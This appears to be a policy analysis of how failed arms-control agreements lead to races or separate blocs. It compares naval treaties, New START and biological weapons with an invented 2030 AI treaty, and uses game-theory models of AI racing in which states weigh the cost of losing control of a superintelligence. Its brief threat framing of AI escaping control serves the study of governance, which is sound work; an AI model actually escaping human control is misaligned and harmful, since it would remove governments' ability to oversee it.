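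Russia had an estimated 1,796 deployed warheads in early 2026, and *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026) estimates that the United States had about 1,770. Both figures exceed the treaty's limit of 1,550 because researchers count the bombs stored at bomber bases, whereas the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead.

Both countries could deploy hundreds more warheads without building new missiles. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load bombers within days or weeks, realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months, and eventually put 400 more on its land-based missiles. Russia could add about 400 on land and 200 to 300 at sea. If both countries added as many warheads as possible, their deployed arsenals would nearly double, but the Federation thinks this is highly unlikely. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator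 of New START, warned senators that Russia could "sprint ahead" if the United States began adding warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*.

The United States and Russia are likely to expand their nuclear forces, but probably not soon. In a press release, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the Swedish research institute SIPRI expected both countries to deploy more warheads in the years ahead. It also described delays and rising costs in the American programme, and strains on the Russian one from sanctions and the war in Ukraine. In September, the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reported American plans for tactical, or shorter-range, nuclear weapons, which New START never covered.

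### What separated the races from the splits

| Agreement | How it failed | What followed | Later agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naval treaties** | Japan gave notice, and the limits lapsed in 1936 | A race and blocs, then war | None before the war |
| **Baruch Plan** | Never agreed | A race and blocs | Nuclear inspections from 1957, a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 |
| **Test moratorium** | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 | A burst of tests | Partial test ban in 1963 |
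| **Biological Weapons Convention** | Secret Soviet cheating | A build-up on one side only | Joint statement in 1992, but no inspection system |
| **Dubai treaty** | 55 of 144 delegations did not sign | Separate rules, no race | None |
| **New START** | Verification stopped, then the treaty lapsed in 2026 | No large build-up by December 2026 | None yet |

In the three cases that led to open races, at least one side had begun preparing before the agreement failed. Soviet physicists were working on a bomb in 1946, British and Japanese designers had planned their battleships before 1937, and Soviet engineers had prepared their tests by the summer of 1961. The rivals also believed that falling behind would be dangerous. When both conditions hold, rivals can do a great deal very quickly once a limit ends.

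Neither side at Dubai feared the other's weapons, and both gained from staying connected. That is the clearest difference between a failure that divides the rules and one that starts an arms race. The failures of the naval treaties and the Baruch Plan did both, because the rivals feared each other's weapons and were already gathering allies.

How an agreement fails seems to matter less. Japan gave two years' formal notice and the Soviet Union gave two days', but a race followed in both cases. Long notice removed most of the benefit of surprise, since Britain was ready to start building two new battleships when the limits ended. After the Soviet announcement in 1961, the United States needed nearly eight months to respond with its own nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

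The biological weapons case is a reason to interpret the other cases cautiously. Nobody raced to match the Soviet programme, partly because nobody could prove how large it was. An outsider in 1985 might have thought the convention was a success. If an AI agreement fails and a calm period seems to follow, the rivals may be holding back, or one of them may be hiding its work well.

Both conditions for an arms race exist now that New START has lapsed. The United States and Russia still have reasons to avoid one, since each already has enough warheads to destroy the other, more would add little safety, and both have trouble paying for the weapons they have ordered. But it is too early to say that a race will not happen, because the treaty lapsed only ten months ago. Japan did not lay the keel of the *Yamato* until more than ten months after the naval limits lapsed.

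### Did failure prepare the way for later agreements?

Failed negotiations sometimes helped later ones succeed. The best example is the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, for which negotiators reused five years of work and dropped the ban on underground tests, which they had been unable to agree on. The Baruch Plan's influence was slower and more indirect. Governments never revived its idea of international ownership, but in 1957 they founded the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites, and in 1968 they opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons between them. The later agreements helped stop other countries from building nuclear weapons, but left the two main rivals free to build more.

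*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that lasting international rules more often come from disasters than from foresight. Its examples include the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 and the financial crisis of 2007–08. Chernobyl is a close parallel to the AI incident channel. Soviet officials were slow to tell neighbouring countries, and within five months governments had adopted a convention requiring states to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. An AI disaster might similarly lead governments to adopt the rules that the incident channel lacks.

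But disasters do not always lead to new rules. The Sverdlovsk leak led to none because Soviet officials could lie about it. They could not hide Chernobyl for long, because Swedish instruments had picked up the radiation. An AI accident inside a company's own computers would be easier to hide than either. Wilkinson and colleagues also stress that governments respond better when they already have institutions and technical expertise. This fits the 1963 treaty, which owed as much to years of talks in Geneva as to the Cuban missile crisis.

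The record on biological weapons is worse. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, and the United States rejected it in 2001. It argued that inspectors would probably miss cheating and might expose the secrets of American biotechnology companies. AI companies would also object that inspectors might expose their secrets.

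Nothing has replaced New START. *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported in August that the United States and Russia were not discussing a successor. In September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would be long and technical, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026). The nuclear dialogue announced in Shenzhen in November could be a start. Xi's statement that day did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it would negotiate, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The omission does not prove that China's policy has changed, but such a change would be important.

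The same article shows how easily disputes unrelated to nuclear weapons can interrupt nuclear arms control. American and Chinese officials met to discuss arms control in November 2023, but China declined to follow up because it objected to American arms transfers to Taiwan. Russia suspended New START over Ukraine.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

All six cases differ from AI in who pays for the work. Private yards built many warships in the 1930s, but only navies bought them, and a shipbuilder could not start a battleship until a government had voted the money. AI companies have their own investors and millions of paying customers. If a limit on AI lapsed, they could start larger training runs without any government decision. A race would begin unless governments restrained their own companies by law.

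The role of companies could also make a treaty harder to sign. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States sees no reason to constrain its AI industry through an international agreement when it could regulate the industry at home. They also argue that China cannot accept outsiders examining its confidential training methods and model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Governments negotiating over AI must protect military secrets, as they did in talks over warheads, and also the trade secrets on which some of their most valuable companies depend.

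Because AI has civilian uses, limiting it involves different sacrifices from limiting nuclear weapons. The parties to New START gave up weapons they hoped never to use. A country that caps AI training may also give up new medicines and economic growth every year the cap lasts, so public support could fade even if the other side kept its word. However, companies that earn money in many countries have something to lose from a breakdown, and this helped keep the world's networks connected after Dubai.

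AI systems are also harder to count than earlier weapons. Spies and naval attachés could watch a battleship being built over three or four years, and instruments could detect a large nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are doing. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say that AI falls into an arms control "dead zone". They argue that its military and civil uses are so closely mixed that checking a limit would mean searching through a rival's military and economic secrets.

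One proposal is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would set standards such as watermarks or distinct hardware to make military systems recognisable. This could help if the main worry is AI in weapons. It would do much less about a race to superintelligence, because the most dangerous model might be one a company had trained for ordinary customers.

Vaynman and Volpe may be too pessimistic about limits on training. Inspectors would verify a cap on training by counting chips, so they would not have to tell military from civil uses. But such a cap could weaken over time, because better methods let developers get more capable models from the same amount of compute. By contrast, two 35,000-ton battleships of the same generation were about equally powerful. A training limit that was strict in 2030 might restrain developers very little by 2035, even if everyone obeyed it.

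It also won't be obvious when an AI race is over. In *Beyond the Space Race*, Scott contrasts AI with the race to the Moon, which had public milestones and a clear end. The Soviet Union could see in July 1969 that it had lost, and then had little reason to hurry. A state trailing in AI might never be sure it had lost, because the leader's advantage could still be temporary.

No single case matches AI well, but each resembles it in some respect. The biological weapons case is the closest on verification, since the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. Dubai is the closest on the role of companies. The test moratorium best shows how much a side can gain by preparing in secret, and the naval treaties show how competitors turn to whatever a limit leaves out. Warheads are the usual comparison but may be among the less useful ones, because New START's limits survived partly because a few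 hundred more warheads would have changed so little. An AI agreement would lack that protection if the winner stood to gain a large advantage.

The invented treaty of 2030 has several of the weaknesses that appeared in these cases. It requires 90 days' notice to withdraw, about an eighth of what Japan had to give. It limits training runs but not the number of chips a country may own, so both sides can build up spare capacity, which New START tried to prevent by capping empty launchers. It does not limit research into better training methods, just as the Washington treaty did not limit the number of cruisers. And because no third country has joined, either party could cite a newcomer's progress as a reason to leave, as American critics of New START did with China.

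## When does a failed agreement lead to a race?

In the historical cases, rivals raced after an agreement failed if they had already begun preparing and thought it dangerous to fall behind. With superintelligence, each side might also fear what it was racing to build. Researchers can weigh these two fears using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They give every outcome a number (a *payoff*) for each side, then look for *stable outcomes*, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice.

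Much of the argument is about which of two games the rivals are playing. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. An agreement cannot last unless something punishes cheating. In a *trust dilemma*, each side would rather hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. Here an agreement can last, but its collapse can start a race that neither side wanted.

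### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that most later ones build on. In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely.

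A safe win is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Each team gives up safety until a little more speed is no longer worth the added risk. With full enmity and µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
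|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra rivals and enmity both make this race more dangerous. Halving the enmity between two teams cuts the 33% to 19% and the 42% to 23%. More surprisingly, information about the teams' relative strength can also increase the danger. A team that knows it is weak gambles on speed, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. Teams without this information take fewer gambles because they cannot tell whether a gamble would help them.

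That is a problem for arms control, because inspections show each side how close the other is. But *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that openness is more dangerous than secrecy only in some races. Its model adds luck, so a higher score improves a state's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. How much it helps depends on the race's "decisiveness", *m*, which runs from 0, where the race is a coin toss, to very high values, where the higher score always wins. In the paper's main example, openness is safer than secrecy when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. States compete less when they can see that they are far apart, and unless the race is very decisive, this outweighs the danger of their finding out that they are close.

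Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately expected it to have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States built quickly to catch up. By 1961, when Washington learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Secrecy had led the Americans to race against a rival that was behind them. The launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 illustrates the other effect. It showed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. The cases show that both effects can occur, but they are poor evidence of which is more common because they were chosen as illustrations.

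### Racing or pausing

Neither model allows a disaster to be worse than total defeat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* does, and it also simplifies the choice. A leader and a laggard each decide once, at the same time, whether to race or pause. A racer accepts a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence (*s* = 0.85), a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses halts development until it can make the system safe (*s* = 1). The pause is temporary, since one side still wins eventually.

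Four quantities determine what the states do:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the size of the leader's advantage, with 0 meaning parity.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *W*.
- The cost of lost control, *C*, falls on both states, whichever of them caused it.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is the part luck plays in who wins. It is the inverse of decisiveness, so σ = 0.1 is the same as *m* = 10.

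When *W* = 1, losing the race is worth 0. If *C* = 2, losing control is then twice as far below defeat as victory is above it.

If both states race or both pause, the leader's chance of winning is *P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses shifts the gap Δ by 1 − *s*, or 0.15, in its favor. Dividing this shift by σ gives the racer's boost, *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ, which is 1.5 when σ = 0.1. If the two states are level, the boost raises the racer's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. If the racer trails by 0.2, its chance rises from 12% to 38%.

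A state's expected payoff is its chance of winning times the value of winning, plus its chance of losing times the value of losing, with the risk of catastrophe counted in both. At parity, with *W* = 1 and *C* = 2, one state's payoffs are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| **State races** | 0.45 | 0.13 |

Each state does best by matching its rival's choice to pause or race, so this is a trust dilemma. Pausing leaves a state only 0.05 better off than racing if the rival also pauses, but 0.19 worse off if the rival races. A state should therefore pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will.

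Whether a state does better to pause or race depends on *C*. Against a rival that pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth about 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). The two are equal when *C* is 1.59, and below that a state races even if its rival pauses. Against a rival that races, pausing becomes the better choice only when *C* exceeds 8.86. This threshold is so high because the rival still wins 82% of the time, so pausing alone reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 12%.

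Away from parity, the leader and the laggard each have two thresholds of their own. If *q* is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice:

- Pausing alongside a rival that pauses pays when *C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))*q*/(1 − *s*) − 1.
- Pausing while the rival races pays when *C* ≥ *sW*(e^*B* − 1)*q*/(1 − *s*) − 1.

With σ = 0.1, a state pauses if *C* is above these values:

| | Parity, *W* = 1 | Gap 0.2, *W* = 1 | Parity, *W* = 0.7 | Gap 0.2, *W* = 0.7 |
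|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader, if the laggard pauses** | 1.59 | always pauses | 0.81 | always pauses |
| **Laggard, if the leader pauses** | 1.59 | 3.56 | 0.81 | 2.19 |
| **Leader, if the laggard races** | 8.86 | 1.35 | 5.91 | 0.65 |
| **Laggard, if the leader races** | 8.86 | 16.38 | 5.91 | 11.16 |

### Four possible worlds

The thresholds divide the possible cases into four "worlds". In *Preemption*, the only stable outcome is that both states race. In *Trust*, two outcomes are stable, one where both race and one where both pause. In *Subversion*, the leader pauses and the laggard races. In *Safe Harmony*, both pause without needing to trust each other.

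With a gap of 0.2 and *W* = 1, both states race if *C* is below 1.35, and both pause if it is above 3.56. Between those values the leader pauses and the laggard races, so a *C* of 2 gives Subversion. The leader can be careful because it will probably win anyway, whereas racing triples the laggard's small chance of winning.

The invented treaty of 2030 began with an American lead of eight months. To place it in the model, suppose that skipping safety work would bring either country to superintelligence six months sooner. Racing is worth 0.15, so each month is worth 0.025, and an eight-month lead is a gap of 0.2. With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the worlds are then:

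| Cost of lost control | No lead | Three-month lead | Eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***C* = 1** | Preemption | Preemption | Preemption |
| ***C* = 2** | Trust | Preemption | Subversion |
| ***C* = 4** | Trust | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| ***C* = 10** | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

In the row for *C* = 2, a leader that is eight months ahead holds back even if the laggard races. At three months it no longer can, and both race. Mutual restraint becomes possible only when the lead is below about five weeks. A treaty that lets the laggard catch up slowly could therefore take both countries through the most dangerous stage on the way to parity.

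*Safety Not Guaranteed* presents an earlier model with a more hopeful result. In it, a laggard does not use a risky technology until it catches up, provided that the laggard is not very capable or the two sides are only moderately hostile. If this result holds, Subversion may be mainly a problem between bitter enemies, the case that *W* = 1 describes.

### What the treaty's collapse would change

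The treaty's end has a different effect in each world. In Preemption, the treaty could not have held unless inspections and penalties changed the payoffs. Without them, both countries would have signed for show or cheated from the start, and the formal collapse in 2032 would only reveal a race already under way.

In Subversion only the laggard has a reason to break the treaty. China would build the undeclared data centre, and the United States would do best to keep pausing even after finding it. With *C* = 2 and an eight-month lead, the chance of catastrophe would be about 6% if the United States kept pausing and 15% if both countries raced. An American government that gave notice and resumed training would have to believe either that losing control was less harmful than *C* = 2 implies, or that its lead had shrunk below about seven months. The second belief would be reasonable after two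 years under a cap that did not restrict research into better training methods.

The collapse itself causes a race only in Trust. The race can start there even if both countries wanted the treaty to last and neither cheated. If the satellite pictures cut Washington's confidence that Beijing was complying from 90% to 70%, that would be enough to start a race, because in this example Washington must be at least 79% confident to keep holding back. Each country's payoff would then fall from 0.50 to 0.13. In Safe Harmony, the treaty could lapse without causing a race, because each country would be holding back for its own sake.

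Observers would struggle to tell these worlds apart before the collapse. In Trust and Safe Harmony, inspectors would report full compliance year after year, and they might report the same in Subversion if the laggard hid its work well. The payoffs depend on what leaders privately fear and hope for, which inspectors cannot measure.

### Changing the size of the prize

If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, perhaps by sharing in new medicines and economic growth and not having to fear conquest. At parity, both countries now race only if *C* is below 0.81, so a *C* of 1 moves from Preemption to Trust. States also need less confidence in each other to hold back. With *C* = 2, a state should pause if it is at least 42% sure that its rival will too, down from 79%.

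Even with the smaller prize, the laggard races when *C* = 2 and the lead is eight months, because *C* is below its threshold of 2.19. The laggard would stop only if the winner's advantage fell to about 0.66.

Uncertainty has a stronger effect in this example. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, both countries pause with the same eight-month lead, even when *W* is 1, because cutting corners no longer improves the laggard's chances much. But governments cannot choose how uncertain a technology is, and uncertainty usually falls as the work advances. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists on all sides were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments knew roughly what a bomb would take, and American spending rose steeply. A treaty on superintelligence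 could fail for the same reason once engineers see how to build the technology, even if neither side's intentions change.

Governments have more influence over the prize for winning the race. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer because each side loses something by leaving. But when technological leadership is very valuable, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is within certain limits.

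### How worried are governments?

The most hopeful claim in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* is that a halt may be closer than people assume, because the perceived harm from losing control is rising. As evidence, the paper cites the more than 30,000 people who signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks later that year, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which made developers share safety test results with the government.

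This is weak evidence about *C*. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and opinion polls show that people are worried but not how they would weigh a catastrophe against defeat by a rival. The formulas also pose a problem that the argument leaves out, because a state's choice depends on the ratio of *C* + 1 to *W*, so fear and ambition can rise together and cancel out. Suppose leaders at parity start with *C* = 1 and *W* = 0.7, which gives Trust. If impressive new systems then persuade them that *C* is 1.5 and *W* is 1, they move into Preemption even though they are 50% more afraid of losing control.

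The two countries' fears may also differ. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and puts *C* at 4, while the laggard puts it at 1. The leader pauses and the laggard races. If the leader puts *C* at 1 and the laggard puts it at 4, each country pauses if it expects the other to, so a treaty could still hold. On these numbers, an agreement depends more on the laggard's fear than on the leader's.

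### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), presents a simpler model. Two equal countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to build AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* when AGI arrives. A country that stays at the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, less than half, of being first.

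Accelerating alone therefore adds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) to a country's expected payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than *c* and a trust dilemma if it is less. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 20%. The gain is then 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is 2 and a trust dilemma if *c* is 3.

Mutual racing is stable in either case, however large *c* is. Once one country accelerates, both will suffer *c* anyway, so the other loses nothing more by joining in. Tan (2025) builds a theory on this point in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. He models rivals who are already racing and finds that the shared harm from a catastrophe cancels out of their decision about when to deploy AGI. They deploy even when they expect a net loss, and a larger catastrophe widens the range of cases in which they do so. He predicts that even a serious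 AI accident would not stop them, because the winner would still take everything.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* differs from the four-worlds model on whether one country's caution makes anyone safer while the other races. Tan assumes it does not, because the cautious country bears the same risk and loses its chance of victory. In the four-worlds model, caution helps a little, because the cautious country may still win and build a safe system. A sufficiently fearful state in that model therefore stops racing even if its rival continues, though the fear required may be very high. Tan's assumption seems too strong if the leader is far ahead, since the leader's own precautions then largely determine how safe the first superintelligence is. It is more plausible when the race is close. Under either assumption, a race is easier to prevent than to stop, so the first months after an agreement fails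 matter a great deal.

Tan suggests two remedies. A country that caused a disaster could be liable for twice its cost, or the winner could promise to share the prize. No court could collect such damages from a nuclear power. Sharing is more realistic and has the same effect as a smaller *W*, but the loser would have to believe that the winner would keep its promise.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. Those who want to race believe that superintelligence would defeat any army and that states care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if they are right, a rival that saw itself losing might attack first, and the system itself would be deadly if it escaped control. Even a controlled system would give the few people controlling it enough power to overthrow their own government. A rational state would therefore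 prefer that nobody raced.

They give each side 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one that holds back gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. The threshold in the four-worlds example was 79%. Both games are trust dilemmas, so we can learn little from that label alone about how easily an agreement would survive a setback.

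The important number is the payoff of 2 for winning unopposed. It makes winning hardly better than a mutual race, but a government that trusted its engineers and its constitution would set it much higher. Katzke and Futerman give an example that supports this point. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it fears Chinese dominance as much as extinction, it builds. Their argument works best against people who think superintelligence would be both all-powerful and easy to control, but it does not prove that governments see the game as Katzke and Futerman do.

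### Would a lead grow?

The winner's advantage depends partly on whether a small lead in AI grows into a large one. The main reason to expect that it would is a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research. Rendall and colleagues describe feedback through better software, better chips and faster chip production, and see early signs of this feedback in the use of AI agents for engineering.

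Nobody knows how fast technology could advance. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, researchers whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI keeps scaling up and nobody agrees to slow down. Their forecast is about overall progress, not the gap between rivals.

Faster progress turns the same delay into a larger gap. If both countries double their pace, a rival eight months behind is still eight months behind, but those eight months now contain as much progress as 16 months did before. The delay itself also grows if the leader's AI is better at research. If the leader's AI doubles its pace while the laggard's weaker AI increases the laggard's pace by only 50%, the leader would gain another six months' worth of progress, at the old pace, every year.

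The laggard's AI might be just as helpful, though, and a laggard can copy methods that the leader spent years discovering. Feedback through chips is also likely to be slower than through software, because chip factories take years to build.

A technical lead must then turn into power. Katzke and Futerman think only a sudden leap would give one state a decisive military advantage. If progress were gradual, the benefits would spread across borders, and rivals would see the danger early enough to steal the technology or interfere with the project. They add that a country might gain more from using AGI throughout its economy than from building it first. This leaves *W* very uncertain. Even if AI greatly speeds up AI research, one country's lead over another may not grow.

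Governments may act before anyone knows how large *W* is, and a mistaken belief that it is large affects their choices just as much as a correct one. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought AGI gave its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures.

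### Repeated choices

In most of these models each side chooses once, but real governments and companies can change course every few months. Repeated choices can help an agreement hold, because a state that cheats can expect its rival to respond by racing.

Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, with a fixed chance that AGI arrives in each. Between rounds the countries earn ordinary returns from AI, so restraint can last if these returns are higher when both hold back. In the example with a gain of 2.4 and a cost of 2, the net incentive to race is 0.4. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint lasts only if a country earns about 0.04 more per round by keeping to the normal pace than by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it must earn 0.4 more. As AGI gets closer, a treaty that was easy to keep in 2030 could therefore become impossible by 2035. When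 the cost is larger than the gain, the approach of AGI strengthens restraint instead.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can continuously adjust how fast they develop AI. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster rises with the gap between the most capable AI and what researchers know how to make safe. The companies race when the danger is low, but when it is high the leader paces itself, waiting for safety research to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and pacing are stable, as in Trust.

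The formula gives the yearly risk of disaster from racing above which both companies do better by keeping to a safe pace. Suppose racing would raise both companies' profits by 10% a year, and safety research moves half as fast as development at full speed. Keeping to a safe pace then lowers growth by five percentage points a year, and the threshold is a yearly risk of about 5%.

Secrecy is harmful in this model. If a company can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a lead before its rival responds, so it gains more from cheating. *Racing to the Precipice* reached the opposite conclusion because its teams chose only once and could not punish each other. An AI treaty would last for years, so this model, in which companies choose repeatedly, is probably the better guide.

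### Companies, third countries and blocs

Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to the United States and China, but companies and states have different payoffs. In their model, a company loses only its future profits in a disaster. A government should also care about the people harmed, so it has more reason to hold back than its companies do. The two-country models assume that a government that decides to pause can make its companies pause. If the government cannot, or if an election is near and the economy depends on AI, the country may race even though its leaders would prefer to stop.

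The two-player models also leave out third countries. In Armstrong and colleagues' five-team race, ignorance no longer protected anyone, and the chance of disaster was at least 60%. This result suggests that the invented treaty would become weaker if a third country came close to the frontier, even if the United States and China still trusted each other. The models also don't allow a state to sabotage its rival's data centres. Sabotage could make racing less attractive or start a war.

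None of the models includes blocs. Allies that merged their projects would reduce the number of competitors, which usually lowers the risk. But blocs that stopped trading with each other would raise the winner's advantage, because the losing side would no longer share in the winner's medicines, products and growth. In the example at parity with *C* = 1, ending that trade could raise *W* from 0.7 to 1 and turn a trust dilemma into a race. Separate blocs can therefore help cause an unconstrained race, even if the governments that formed them only wanted to protect themselves.

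## When does a failed agreement lead to separate blocs?

A failed agreement leads to separate blocs when other countries must choose a side to get the technology they need. The United States and China already have their own laws, companies and laboratories, so whether the world splits depends largely on other countries. First, a body that both powers accepted loses its authority or never gains any. Other governments then align with whichever power supplies their chips and AI models, and the two groups write different standards and safety tests. Eventually, changing supplier becomes so expensive that the blocs remain even after the original dispute ends.

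Europe split into two blocs over colour television after governments failed to agree on a single standard at conferences in Vienna in 1965 and Oslo in 1966. The Soviet Union and most of its allies chose the French system, SECAM, while most of western Europe chose the West German one, PAL. Several eastern European countries changed to PAL only in the 1990s, after communism fell. The split annoyed manufacturers and viewers, but it gave no country a reason to race the others.

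### The common body

AI has no common body with much authority to lose. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments, but it cannot overrule its members, and working by consensus tends to weaken whatever they agree. Chatham House, the London institute behind Wilkinson and colleagues' report, adds that the United States has weakened international institutions by leaving several of them, while China is strengthening parallel institutions of its own.

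The newest of these is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) listed Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. China Central Television reported that Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and five others signed at the end of the month. By November WAICO had 38 founding members, according to Xinhua, and the United States was not among them.

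WAICO is no longer just a proposal, but it is not yet a working institution. China became the first country to ratify the agreement when its legislature approved it on 6 November, and Russia published its acceptance on 18 November, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. China's foreign ministry still speaks of preparing the organisation and getting it running.

Accounts differ on how far WAICO competes with the UN. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), summarising the Chinese magazine Caixin, called it a push to shape the rules "outside the United Nations system". But Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that the agreement upholds the purposes of the UN Charter, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing. WAICO's practical work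 will probably begin with training and access to technology. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years. WAICO would become a serious rival to other bodies if it began to certify AI systems, because its members might then accept only its certificates.

The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2024 that breakaway bodies are especially common among strategic adversaries, and recommended wide membership on at least some issues as a remedy. It praised Britain for inviting China to the first AI safety summit in 2023. By that standard, an organisation that the United States never joins is a bad sign, regardless of its charter.

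### China's draft export controls

Most governments cannot build frontier AI, so they care more about getting it than about regulating it. Chatham House observes that many developing countries put access to data, computing power and infrastructure ahead of writing their own rules, and that investment attracts them more than policy does. A power that controls access can therefore draw other countries to its side.

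China took a step towards controlling access on 16 October 2026. Its Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its science ministry published a draft that would ban or restrict the export of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The AI entries cover large models, agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), computing clusters and information processing. The ministry's explanations, as Xinhua reported them, and two Chinese press accounts give the following picture:

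| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| **Export banned** | AI that writes and mutates malicious code; models trained on China's most sensitive data; high-performance agents built for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure |
| **Licence required** | AI that helps to find software flaws; the core technology of the most capable models; installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad |
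| **Licence granted more or less automatically** | Releasing AI technology as open source; Chinese companies' own data centres abroad; having chips made abroad; joint research that uses foreign resources |
| **Not covered** | Technology already public; foreign customers' use of a Chinese model through an app, a website or a programming interface |

A model is restricted if it took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable models, according to Rong (2026) in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in a Chinese current-affairs magazine. Rong judges that Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the parameter limit. The open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are exempt because anyone can already download them, but ERNIE 5.0 is closed and doesn't qualify for that exemption. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks in the top ten but is also exempt,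 because its maker has published it in full on the website of Hugging Face, an American company.

So the draft would do little to cut foreigners off from Chinese AI. It is odd from a safety standpoint, because a model that anyone can modify could be exported freely, while one that its maker still controls might need a licence. The ministry mentions the risk of losing control of AI, but judging by the exemptions, it seems to care at least as much about keeping foreign users.

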